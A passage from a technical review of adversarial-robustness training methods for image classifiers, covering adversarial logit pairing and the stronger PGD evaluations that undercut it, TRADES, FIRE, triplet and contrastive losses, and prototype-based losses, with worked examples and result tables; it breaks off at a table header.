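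Kannan and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack and reported the worst result, but the test was weak because none of the attacks ran for more than ten steps or moved a pixel by more than 2/255 per step. Ten such steps move a pixel value by at most 20 levels, while the permitted range is 32 levels wide, so a pixel that started near one edge of the range could not have reached the other. The results still passed one of the standard sanity checks, since white-box attacks did more damage than transferred ones.

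Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a trained network that Kannan and colleagues had released. The accompanying evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps, and they found that increasing this to 100 reduced accuracy significantly. They then ran their own implementation of standard PGD until it converged, for up to 1,000 steps. Under this targeted attack, the network gave the correct label to 0.6% of the images and the attacker's chosen label to 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

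They did this with PGD, an existing attack. Their plots of the loss around test images showed that ALP sometimes made the loss lower and bumpier close to the image, which is an instance of gradient masking. PGD needed more steps against the ALP network than against an ordinarily trained one, but at the full budget both networks' accuracy fell to roughly 0%.

Engstrom and colleagues also found two ways the defence departs from the worst-case problem that adversarial training is meant to solve. First, in the version they analysed, the cross-entropy term covers only clean images, so attacked images enter the loss only through the pairing term. Second, the training attack is targeted, so it may miss a different wrong class that is much easier to produce. A network that resists attacks aimed at a particular class, such as "ship", may therefore still fail against attacks that accept any wrong class.

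In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network but said the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models. They were investigating those models when Engstrom and colleagues published their note. According to the repository with the attack code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the released model was a ResNet-v2-50 trained on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, while the 27.9% came from an InceptionV3. The 0.6% therefore does not strictly refute the 27.9%, but it removes most of the reason to believe it, because the original figure rests on ten-step attacks and the released network's weakness showed only under a longer attack.

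### What a thorough search found

Results on the released network did not show whether ALP works when training also applies cross-entropy to attacked images, as Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own networks with all three penalties on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. For each dataset, they searched over many combinations of PGD step size and number of steps, then ran the best attack from many random starts. They counted an image as correctly classified only if every run failed on it.

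The attack settings mattered a great deal. The usual attack on MNIST takes 40 steps of 0.01, a total of 0.4, which is too short to cross a permitted range 0.6 wide. Mosbach and colleagues took 200 steps of about 0.2 from each of 10,000 random starts. That is two million steps per image, 50,000 times as many as in the usual test. On CIFAR-10 they used 400 steps and 100 starts. The two methods that need little compute failed against these stronger attacks.

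| Dataset and penalty | Usual PGD | Better settings, one start | Better settings, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The restarts show how the penalties had hindered the attack. For single MNIST images, Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of each of the 10,000 runs. A loss above −ln 0.1, or 2.30, means that the image is misclassified, because the correct class has a probability below 10% and, with ten classes, some other class must have more. For some images, only a few runs reached such a loss. The adversarial inputs existed, but the loss surface had many local peaks, and most runs stopped on a low one.

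SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, was not enough to reveal this. It estimates the slope from the network's outputs at many randomly shifted copies of the image. When Mosbach and colleagues ran it with one start, the squeezed MNIST network kept 54.1% accuracy, compared with 39.0% under a single run of well-tuned PGD.

ALP did better than the methods that need little compute. The next table gives accuracy under the strongest PGD attack for networks trained with and without the pairing term, and shows whether the cross-entropy was computed on half-clean batches or only on attacked images. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two datasets. The CIFAR-10 budget is twice the usual one, which partly explains the low accuracy there.

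| Dataset and batches | Without ALP | With ALP | Clean accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, half clean | 88.2% | 89.9% | 99.1% → 98.3% |
| MNIST, all attacked | 88.0% | 85.7% | 98.9% → 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, half clean | 7.3% | 10.5% | 73.8% → 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10, all attacked | 6.7% | 6.4% | 65.7% → 65.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, half clean | 9.4% | 13.5% | 46.3% → 45.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, all attacked | 16.3% | 16.5% | 41.2% → 37.0% |

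ALP added between 1.7 and 4.1 points when half of each batch was clean, and practically nothing when every image was attacked. Mosbach and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 images, so the 0.2-point gain on fully attacked Tiny ImageNet batches amounts to two images, while the 3.2-point gain on CIFAR-10 amounts to 32, which is harder to attribute to chance. The Tiny ImageNet gain also came with a 4.2-point drop in clean accuracy.

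One possible explanation is that half-clean batches give attacked images too little weight and the pairing term restores some of that weight. The Tiny ImageNet figures fit this explanation, because replacing the clean half of the batch with attacked images raised accuracy from 9.4% to 16.3%, more than adding ALP did. But the same replacement slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, which does not fit. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the gains were real or whether ALP had merely made the loss surface harder to search.

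Results also depended on the dataset for ALP without cross-entropy on attacked images, the variant that Engstrom and colleagues had attacked. This variant kept 10.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the best figure in that comparison, but only 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues had also released a network of this kind, trained first on the full ImageNet and then adapted to Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy was 31.8% under the usual PGD attack, close to the accuracy originally claimed, but 3.6% under the strongest attack.

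Researchers have continued to use the pairing term, sometimes with attention maps. *Adaptive Adversarial Logits Pairing* (2020) found that for a noticeable share of images the pairing term gets too much weight and obstructs the classification loss. This can happen when the network misclassifies the clean image, for example by giving a photograph of a cat the logits (1, 2, −1), where the highest value is for dog. If the attacked version has the same wrong logits, the pairing penalty is zero, and it rises if training corrects only one of the two.

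### Penalising what the attack maximises

TRADES, a widely used relative of adversarial training, also penalises the difference between clean and attacked outputs, but it compares probabilities instead of logits and chooses the attacked image differently. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, give its loss as

CE(x, y) + λ · max over x′ of KL(q(x) ‖ q(x′))

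Here q(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, and the maximum covers every x′ within the budget. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(q ‖ q′) = Σₖ qₖ · ln(qₖ / q′ₖ)

For the cat photograph, the attack changes the probabilities from 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5% to 25.9%, 70.5% and 3.5%. The divergence is 0.705 · ln(0.705/0.259) + 0.259 · ln(0.259/0.705), or about 0.45. With the usual λ = 6, the penalty is 2.7, and the cross-entropy on the clean image adds 0.35. Unlike ALP's penalty, the divergence does not change if all the logits for one of the two images shift by the same amount.

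The choice of x′ matters more than the choice of distance. In ALP, the attack optimises a different quantity from the one the penalty measures. Suppose the attacker can reach two altered versions of the cat photograph, one with logits (1.8, 0.8, 0) and the other with logits (1, 2, −1). An attack that targets "ship" picks the first because the classifier gives it a higher probability of being a ship. The classifier still labels that image "cat", and the pairing penalty is 1.08. Training then uses this image, and the second, which the classifier labels "dog", never enters the loss.

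TRADES trains on the second image because its divergence from the clean image is larger, about 0.45 compared with 0.04 for the first. The penalty is large whenever the search finds a permitted image, whatever its label, on which the network's output changes a lot.

If the search always found the largest KL divergence within the budget, a small enough penalty would guarantee that no permitted perturbation could change the label. By Pinsker's inequality, no class probability can differ between the two images by more than √(KL/2). The cat leads the dog by 44.6 percentage points, so at least one of the two probabilities has to move by 22.3 points or more before the label can change to "dog". If the largest divergence were below 0.099, that could not happen. Ship is further behind, so the label could not change to "ship" either. ALP offers no such guarantee, because its penalty may be small at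 the image its attack found and large elsewhere.

PGD only approximates the maximum, so TRADES gives no guarantee either. PGD also has to start from a slightly shifted image, because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so its slope there is also zero.

Kannan and colleagues compared ALP with virtual adversarial training, a method for learning from unlabelled data that also attacks by maximising the KL divergence and then trains to reduce it. On MNIST, virtual adversarial training improved on adversarial training but did consistently worse than ALP. They suggested that the gradients of the KL divergence may become too small, or that ALP may benefit from penalising a shift common to all the logits. The comparison used only MNIST and came before anyone had exposed the weakness of the usual PGD settings, so it is weak evidence about which method is more robust.

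Picot and colleagues ran a stronger test. They used each method to train five large networks (WideResNet-34-10) on CIFAR-10, then attacked them using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 87.6% | 44.1% |
| Adversarial training, stopped early | 85.6% | 51.7% |
| TRADES | 84.8% | 52.1% |

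TRADES kept eight points more accuracy under attack than the basic method but lost about three points on clean images. The gain persisted under AutoAttack, unlike ALP's gain on ImageNet.

Adversarially trained networks can overfit late in training, and stopping earlier avoids this. As the middle row shows, early stopping alone, with no distance term, raised accuracy under attack by 7.6 points. This almost eliminates the robustness advantage of TRADES, which is 0.4 points ahead of the early-stopped network under attack and 0.8 points behind it on clean images. The early-stopped result itself varied by more than half a point between runs. Early stopping was far slower in these tests, taking 42 hours of training compared with 18 for TRADES.

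### Other distances between predictions

Once the attack and the penalty share one measure, a designer can replace the KL divergence with a different measure and leave the rest alone. Picot and colleagues did this with the Fisher–Rao distance, which treats each list of probabilities as a point on a curved surface and measures the shortest path along that surface:

d(q, q′) = 2 · arccos( Σₖ √(qₖ · q′ₖ) )

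Their loss, FIRE, is the cross-entropy on the clean image plus λ · d², and the training attack maximises d. In the cat example, the sum inside the arccosine is 0.891, so d is 0.943 and d² is 0.890.

Half of that is 0.445, almost the same as the KL divergence of 0.446. The values match closely because, as Picot and colleagues show, the divergence approximates d²/2 when the two predictions are close. The measures diverge when the predictions differ greatly. The Fisher–Rao distance cannot exceed π, while the KL divergence grows without limit as the attacked image's probability for the original class approaches zero. A few badly misclassified images can therefore dominate a batch under TRADES but not under FIRE.

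Picot and colleagues first compared FIRE and TRADES on a problem small enough to solve completely, with two classes, two input values and an attacker who could move an input only a limited straight-line distance. The most accurate classifier scored 78.4% on clean inputs and 18.3% under attack, and the most robust one scored 60.8% and 30.9%. A range of best compromises lies between them, where one accuracy can rise only if the other falls. Varying λ allowed FIRE to reach the whole range. TRADES missed part of this range, including the compromise with the highest average of the two accuracies.

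On real images the difference was small. Picot and colleagues gave both losses the same network and training schedule, and averaged five runs.

| Dataset and budget | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack | FIRE, clean | FIRE, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.3% | 94.3% | 99.2% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 85.8% | 50.5% | 86.0% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 59.6% | 25.9% | 61.0% | 26.4% |

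FIRE's one-point gain on CIFAR-10 is about three times the spread between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Training with FIRE was also about 20% faster.

It is less clear that the gain comes from the new distance. Picot and colleagues chose λ = 12 for FIRE from their own CIFAR-10 experiments but took λ = 6 for TRADES from the original paper. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half of d², so a weight of 12 on d² acts like a weight of 24 on the divergence, which made FIRE's penalty about four times as strong as that of TRADES. TRADES also did less well with this training schedule than with its own. In the earlier comparison, TRADES kept 52.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.7 points more than FIRE, although FIRE was 1.2 points more accurate on clean images.

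FIRE helped less when Picot and colleagues combined it with other improvements. Self-adaptive training, which replaces the fixed labels with softer ones that change during training, kept 53.1% on CIFAR-10, and adding FIRE raised this to 53.3%. With 500,000 additional training images, FIRE reached 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for the best rival that used extra images. The first gain is smaller than the variation between runs of the rival method, and the second is about equal to it. The extra images helped far more than the loss did, since FIRE had scored 51.5% without them on a somewhat larger network.

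More recent work keeps the KL divergence and changes how it acts during training. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, prove that the divergence is equivalent to the sum of two simpler losses, in the sense that the sum has the same gradients. Write z and z′ for the clean and attacked logits and q and q′ for the probabilities. With suitable constants, the sum is

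½ · Σ over pairs j < k of qⱼqₖ · [(zⱼ − zₖ) − (z′ⱼ − z′ₖ)]² − Σₖ qₖ · ln q′ₖ

The first part moves the clean logits towards the attacked ones. It closely resembles ALP in that it squares changes in the logits, but it uses only the gaps between classes and weights each gap by the probabilities of the two classes. The second part is a cross-entropy that uses the clean image's probabilities as labels for the attacked image, which moves the attacked logits towards the clean ones.

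In the cat example, the gap between cat and dog changes from +1 to −1. The squared change is 4, and multiplying it by the weight, 0.705 × 0.259 ≈ 0.183, gives 0.73. The two gaps that involve the ship add 0.03. About 96% of the first part therefore comes from the one pair of classes that the network might confuse. ALP weights all logits equally, so on ImageNet a large part of its penalty can come from hundreds of classes that are implausible for the image.

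Cui and colleagues use this result to make two changes. They restore the effect of the first part of the loss in knowledge distillation, where a network learns to imitate the predictions of a fixed one. That part otherwise has no effect, because no gradient reaches the fixed predictions. They also add information about whole classes, so that training treats images of the same class more consistently. This second change matters more for adversarial training, because TRADES already passes gradients to both the clean and the attacked image.

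The code page *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler (DKL) Divergence Loss* claims record robustness on the RobustBench leaderboard under AutoAttack, dated 20 May 2023, both with and without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). The use of AutoAttack makes this better evidence than the early results for ALP. But a leaderboard record reflects the whole training recipe, and FIRE's results with and without extra images show how little of such a score may depend on the distance term.

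## Does a triplet loss on the features help?

ALP and TRADES compare an attacked image only with its clean original. A triplet loss also uses an image from another class, so it can penalise the model when an attacked image of a cat lies closer to images of dogs than to other images of cats. It usually compares features instead of logits.

Mao, Zhong and colleagues added a triplet loss to adversarial training in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, after measuring where attacks move the features. On CIFAR-10, they divided the average feature distance from attacked images to clean images of the same class by the average distance between clean images of that class. With an ordinarily trained network and an attack budget of 8/255, the ratio was 3.6. Adversarial training reduced it to 1.34. With ALP it was still 2.31, so pairing the logits had not kept the features near their own class.

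They also measured how close misclassified images came to the wrong class. On Tiny ImageNet, even after adversarial training, these images were slightly closer to the clean images of the wrong class than those clean images were to one another.

### Anchor, positive and negative

A triplet consists of an anchor, a positive from the same class and a negative from a different class. The loss is

max(0, D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + α)

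Here α is the margin. The loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least α. Mao and colleagues use an angular distance between feature vectors u and v:

D(u, v) = 1 − |u · v| / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) it is 0.6, so the distance is 0.4. Multiplying either vector by ten doesn't change the distance, so the network can't lower this loss by shrinking its features, whereas it can satisfy ALP by shrinking its logits.

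Mao and colleagues used a margin of 0.03 on CIFAR-10. If an attacked cat lies at a distance of 0.10 from another cat and 0.12 from a dog, the loss is 0.10 − 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.01. If training moves the dog out to 0.14, the sum becomes −0.01 and the loss is zero. In angles, the other cat is about 26° away and the dog has moved from 28° to 31°. This triplet then has no further effect on training, although the two cats are no closer than before. ALP's penalty would keep pulling the two sets of logits together until they were identical.

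The full loss, which Mao and colleagues call triplet loss adversarial training (TLA), is

CE(x′, y) + λ₁ · triplet(x′, p, n) + λ₂ · (‖h(x′)‖ + ‖h(p)‖ + ‖h(n)‖)

where x′ is the attacked image, p the positive, n the negative and h the features. On CIFAR-10, λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.001. The last term is a penalty on the length of the feature vectors, which the angular distance ignores. Without some limit, the network could lower the cross-entropy by lengthening its features, which enlarges the logits without turning any vector. Large logits can also hide gradients from an attack, so the penalty is a sensible precaution, but Mao and colleagues took it from earlier work on metric learning and did not report what happens without it.

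### Choosing and attacking the triplet

Mao and colleagues attacked only one image in each triplet, because running PGD on all three would take a lot of compute. They chose the anchor because it appears in both distances, and because an attacked image tends to lie near the boundary between the true class and the false one, where a correction is most useful. The positive is a random clean image of the same class, not the anchor's clean original. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, they added a second triplet with the same anchor and negative but a new positive.

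When they attacked the positive instead of the anchor, accuracy under their strongest PGD test fell from 50.0% to 49.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.8% to 95.6% on MNIST, but did not change on Tiny ImageNet.

The choice of negative mattered more. Most images of other classes lie far enough away to satisfy the margin, so a random negative usually adds nothing to the loss. Finding the nearest one in the whole training set would be slow, and very hard negatives can also slow convergence. Mao and colleagues therefore took the nearest image of another class within a random batch, usually of 500 images on CIFAR-10. With random negatives, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.9% under one run of PGD but fell to 45.6% after 20 random starts, barely above plain adversarial training at 45.2%. With nearest negatives, the extra starts lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, so a single run would have hidden most of the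 benefit of choosing the negatives well.

Larger batches did not steadily improve accuracy. With between 250 and 2,000 candidates, accuracy under a single run of PGD stayed between 50.2% and 51.2%, while the time per training step rose from 2.3 to 6.0 seconds. Two networks apparently trained with the same batch size of 500 scored 51.6% (the one in the main comparison) and 50.5% under this attack, which gives some idea of how much results vary.

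The training attack is ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy. It ignores the triplet term because Mao and colleagues found it inefficient to include the extra distances. As with ALP, the attack can therefore miss a permitted input whose features lie much deeper in the wrong class. The consequences are milder here because the cross-entropy loss includes the attacked image and the method always uses adversarial training.

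Other settings mattered little on MNIST. Reducing the margin to zero gave 96.6% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 96.7% at the best margin. Moving the loss to an earlier layer or to the logits lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

### Results under PGD and AutoAttack

The next table gives accuracy under PGD with 20 random starts, using budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

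| Dataset | Adversarial training | ALP | TLA | Clean accuracy, adversarial training → TLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.9% | 94.9% | 96.8% | 99.2% → 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 46.0% | 50.0% | 87.1% → 86.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.3% | 19.8% | 20.5% | 44.8% → 40.9% |

The gain on Tiny ImageNet is doubtful. It came with a 3.9-point drop in clean accuracy, and it almost disappeared under C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses the margin between logits instead of the cross-entropy. After ten steps of C&W, accuracy was 17.3% with adversarial training and 17.5% with TLA. Mao and colleagues also initialized TLA from the adversarially trained network on this dataset, so TLA had more training.

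A smaller network on CIFAR-10 also gained little from TLA. Its accuracy under PGD was 34.8% after adversarial training and 35.4% after TLA, and under C&W the difference was 0.1 points.

The features moved roughly as intended where accuracy rose. The distance from misclassified images to the wrong class, relative to that class's spread, increased from 1.31 to 1.85 on MNIST and from 1.05 to 1.09 on CIFAR-10, but did not increase on Tiny ImageNet. Mao and colleagues also replaced the final layer with a vote among the 50 nearest images in feature space. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, the vote was correct 51.7% of the time with TLA's features and 47.5% with those from adversarial training. The benefit therefore does not come only from the final layer, although the attacks in this test targeted the original classifier, not the vote.

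Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 network of Mao and colleagues. Their baseline, the network of Mądry and colleagues, is probably the same one used in the original comparison, since both have a clean accuracy of 87.14%.

| Attack on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training | TLA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 starts (Mao and colleagues) | 45.2% | 50.0% | 4.8 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.8% | 49.7% | 4.9 |
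| Auto-PGD, DLR | 44.3% | 47.4% | 3.2 |
| AutoAttack | 44.0% | 47.4% | 3.4 |

About 70% of the original gain survived. The rest disappeared when the attack switched to a different loss, whereas a better search on the cross-entropy had not reduced the gain. TLA had made the cross-entropy slightly less useful to attackers, but there is no sign of severe gradient masking. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left TLA with 57.0% accuracy, well above the white-box results. However, AutoAttack does not attack the features directly, and such an attack would be a natural next test for a loss that shapes them.

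The 3.4-point gain is larger than the one-point difference between the two similar TLA networks, so it is probably not due to chance alone. But changes to ordinary adversarial training can produce gains at least as large. Croce and Hein's comparison includes an adversarially trained network that Engstrom and others released in 2019, which kept 49.3%, and one by Rice and others, who stopped adversarial training early and reached 53.4%. Neither network used a triplet loss, but both also differ from TLA in network design, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the triplet term.

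### Using the clean original as the positive

*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2019) proposes a similar loss, called AT²L. The attacked image is again the anchor, but the positive is its clean original. The negative is an image from the class that the model mistakes the attacked image for, so if an attack makes the model classify a cat as a dog, the negative is an image of a real dog. The loss adds this triplet term to the cross-entropy on both the clean and the attacked image.

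AT²L measures distance as the largest difference in any single value at the last fully connected layer, whose outputs in an ordinary classifier are the logits. An attack changes the cat photograph's logits from (2, 1, −1) to (1, 2, −1), so the distance to the positive is 1. If the negative is 1.5 away and the margin is 1, the value Li and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the loss is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5.

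As with ALP, rescaling the logits is enough to satisfy this loss. Doubling them changes the distances to 2 and 3, which reduces the loss to zero. Using the angular distance prevents this. AT²L has no penalty on the size of the outputs either, so training can satisfy the margin partly by enlarging the logits.

Its baseline was also weaker than PGD training. Li and colleagues built a full set of attacked images against the current network, retrained on that set, and repeated this, instead of generating new attacks for each batch. They used either gradient-based attacks (FGSM, a single-step targeted attack and multi-step versions of both), C&W, or a mixture. The table shows error rates, not accuracies, after ten rounds, without and with the triplet term. Cats vs. Dogs is a two-class set of photographs.

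| Dataset | Attacks used in training | Error under FGSM | Error under C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats vs. Dogs | Gradient-based | 11.6% → 8.3% | 96.2% → 93.1% |
| Cats vs. Dogs | Mixture | 19.6% → 11.3% | 22.2% → 12.0% |
| MNIST | Gradient-based | 46.3% → 40.3% | 88.7% → 89.3% |
| MNIST | Mixture | 54.9% → 37.2% | 55.7% → 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient-based | 50.3% → 41.8% | 98.8% → 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixture | 63.7% → 44.3% | 61.1% → 44.4% |

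These improvements are much larger than TLA's, but they are weak evidence of robustness. In Mao and colleagues' tests, PGD training gave an error rate of only 2.7% under FGSM on MNIST at the same budget of 0.3, while the lowest error rate here is 37.2%. The networks trained on gradient-based attacks failed almost completely against C&W, with or without the triplet term. Li and colleagues ran C&W as a search for the smallest change that fools the network, so its error rates depend on when the search stops and do not correspond to a fixed budget. It is also unclear how much the attacker knew, because Li and colleagues call these attacks white-box but also describe them as transferred from known networks.

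In a separate experiment, they dropped the cross-entropy on attacked images and kept only the triplet term. Under FGSM this did no worse than their version of adversarial training, and combining the two did best. They also added the term to defences that rely on masked gradients. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the error rate of thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of on–off values, from 20.9% to 13.4% under an iterative attack designed for that defence. Athalye and colleagues had already broken defences of this kind, so a lower error rate on them may reflect that adversarial inputs are harder for the attacker to find.

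### When the true class changes

An invariance attack changes what a picture means to people while keeping the classifier's answer the same, which is the opposite of the attacks so far. For example, an attacker might close the gaps in a handwritten 3 until people read it as an 8, while the classifier still labels it "3". Adversarial training can make a classifier more vulnerable to this attack, because it teaches the classifier to ignore every change within the budget, including changes that matter to people.

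*Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, by Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh, extends the triplet loss to cover both kinds of attack. The anchor is a clean image. One triplet uses an FGSM image as its positive, and a second uses an image from an invariance attack. The results are averages over three runs on MNIST.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | Invariance attack |
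|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 99.0% | 99.0% | 85.7% |
| With the FGSM triplet | 99.4% | 99.2% | 82.5% |
| With both triplets | 99.1% | 99.0% | 87.8% |

The FGSM triplet alone lowered accuracy under the invariance attack by 3.2 points, which fits the expected trade-off. Adding the second triplet raised accuracy by more than that. However, only the last network had trained on invariance attacks, so it had an advantage over the other two in this test. FGSM barely reduced the accuracy of any of the three networks, so the middle column can't show whether the triplets help against ordinary attacks.

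Ovalle and colleagues also do not state which label the altered images carry. If the 3 that now reads as an 8 were the positive for an anchor showing a 3, the loss would pull the two together and strengthen the error it is meant to correct. The term makes sense only if the altered image is a positive for an 8. Ovalle and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Contrastive losses

A contrastive loss compares the anchor with many images at once. In its common InfoNCE form, with s for the similarity between two feature vectors, it is

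−ln( e^s(anchor, positive) / Σ e^s(anchor, other) )

where the sum covers the positive and all the negatives. If an attacked cat has a similarity of 0.9 to its positive, 0.8 to a dog and 0.1 to a ship, the loss is about 0.86. The dog contributes 38% of the sum and the ship 19%, so training pushes harder against the dog. Nearby negatives receive more weight without a separate search for them. There is no margin at which the loss reaches zero, so the pushing also continues after the classes are well apart.

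Some versions need no labels. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) adds PGD to SimCLR, which learns features by matching altered copies of the same photograph. A copy and its attacked version form the positive pair, and other photographs are the negatives.

Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, put the contrastive term inside the training attack, the step that Mao and colleagues had left out. Their attack looks for

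max over x′ of [ KL(q(x) ‖ q(x′)) + β · contrastive(x′) ]

and training then lowers the same quantity, together with the cross-entropy on the clean image. With β = 0, this is TRADES. The added term makes the attack move the features away from the image's own class as well as changing the output. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary attacks disturb only some of the unreliable cues in an image. If digits in the training data differ in colour and size as well as shape, an attack that alters only the colour leaves the network free to rely on size. They show that maximising the contrastive term is approximately the same as maximising a triplet loss with a margin of zero and the hardest available negative.

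Too large a β would also destroy cues that truly belong to the class, so they choose β by checking clean and robust accuracy on separate validation images. The positives are all the images that the current network assigns to the same class, so a wrong prediction can put images of the wrong class among them. Choosing positives this way lets the method use unlabelled data, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments only 4,000 of the 50,000 training images have labels.

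Strong attacks are as necessary for testing these losses as for testing the triplet loss. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Nayyem and Rakin, 2024) combines a contrastive loss that uses labels with a margin loss, and reports better accuracy on CIFAR-100 under FGSM, which is too weak an attack to confirm the gain. The 3.4-point gain of the 2019 TLA network may not carry over to newer training methods, whose baselines are much stronger. Showing that it does would require running AutoAttack on networks trained with the same recipe, with and without the added term.

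## Does pushing the classes further apart help?

A triplet loss compares individual images, so its effect depends on which images happen to share a batch. A loss can avoid this by using class centres, or prototypes, which are points in feature space that each stand for a whole class. It can pull every cat's features towards the cat centre and keep that centre far from the others. The wide gap is meant to stop an attacker who can make only tiny changes to the pixels from moving the features across it.

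Two designs from 2019 tried to push the classes further apart, one by learning the class centres during training and the other by fixing them in advance. Both seemed to make a network fairly robust without adversarial training, and more robust when combined with it. Skipping adversarial training would have saved most of the computation.

### Learned centres

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blamed adversarial inputs on how close the classes lie to one another in feature space. Their prototype conformity loss for an image with features f and class y is

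‖f − w_y‖ − [1/(k − 1)] · Σ over j ≠ y of ( ‖f − w_j‖ + ‖w_y − w_j‖ )

where k is the number of classes, w_j is the centre of class j and the distances are straight-line distances. The part before the minus sign pulls the features towards their own centre. The sum pushes them away from the other centres and pushes the centres away from each other. Training adjusts the centres together with the network's weights, and the total loss also includes the ordinary cross-entropy.

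Suppose the three classes are cat, dog and ship. A cat's features lie at a distance of 1 from the cat centre, 4 from the dog centre and 6 from the ship centre. The cat centre is 5 from the dog centre and 6 from the ship centre. The loss is 1 − (4 + 5 + 6 + 6)/2, or −9.5. Moving the dog centre further away makes the loss more negative. Training minimises the loss, so this counts as an improvement.

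Mustafa and colleagues applied the loss at three depths of a 110-layer network to separate the classes before the final layer. They trained with cross-entropy alone for 200 passes through the data, then with the combined loss for another 300. On CIFAR-10, against ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03, accuracy was 13.6% with the loss on the last feature layer alone and 27.2% with it on all three layers.

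The versions with adversarial training were trained on a mix of clean and attacked images, with the budget for each attack drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.05.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.8% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| With the prototype loss | 90.5% | 67.7% | 27.2% |
| With the prototype loss and FGSM training | 91.3% | 75.8% | 42.5% |
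| With the prototype loss and PGD training | 91.9% | 74.9% | 46.7% |

The table has no row for adversarial training without the prototype loss, so it cannot show what the loss adds to such training. Mustafa and colleagues instead compared their network with that of Mądry and colleagues. At a budget of 0.02, they reported 58.5% accuracy under PGD for their own network and 48.5% for the other. Adversarial training also raised their clean accuracy, which is odd because clean accuracy usually falls by several points.

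The attack was weak. Each of its ten steps moved a pixel by a tenth of the budget, so a pixel that started near one edge of the permitted range could get only halfway across. The test of adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet had a similar flaw.

Mustafa and colleagues ran an adaptive attack, which added the prototype loss to the cross-entropy that PGD maximises. This attack lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points without adversarial training and by about two points with PGD training. The network also passed three of the standard checks for gradient masking.

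### Fixed centres

In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) objected to cross-entropy because it leaves features thinly spread. The loss depends only on the gaps between logits, so a network can keep lowering it by moving features further out. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning. Pang and colleagues could not add images, but they hoped that packing each class's features tightly together would give every image enough neighbours.

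An older method, the center loss, already pulled features towards a centre that moves with them. It cannot work alone, because the network can make it zero by shrinking all the features and centres to a single point. Pang and colleagues removed this escape by choosing the centres before training and never moving them. Their Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss is

½ · ‖z − μ_y‖²

where z stands for the features and μ_y for the fixed centre of the correct class. It replaces cross-entropy entirely. If a cat's features lie 2 from the cat centre, the loss is 2. At the centre it is zero, and moving beyond the centre raises it again.

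Pang and colleagues place all the centres at a distance of 10 from the origin and make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. Three centres would form an equilateral triangle. With ten classes, every pair is separated by an angle of 96.4° and a distance of 14.9. The classifier chooses the nearest centre, so an image exactly at its own centre is 7.45 from the closest decision boundary.

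Pang and colleagues tested the loss on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. For adversarial training, they used ten steps of PGD, either targeted or untargeted. The table gives accuracy under untargeted PGD. For the networks with fixed centres, the attack maximised the distance to the correct centre instead of the cross-entropy.

| Adversarial training | Loss | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
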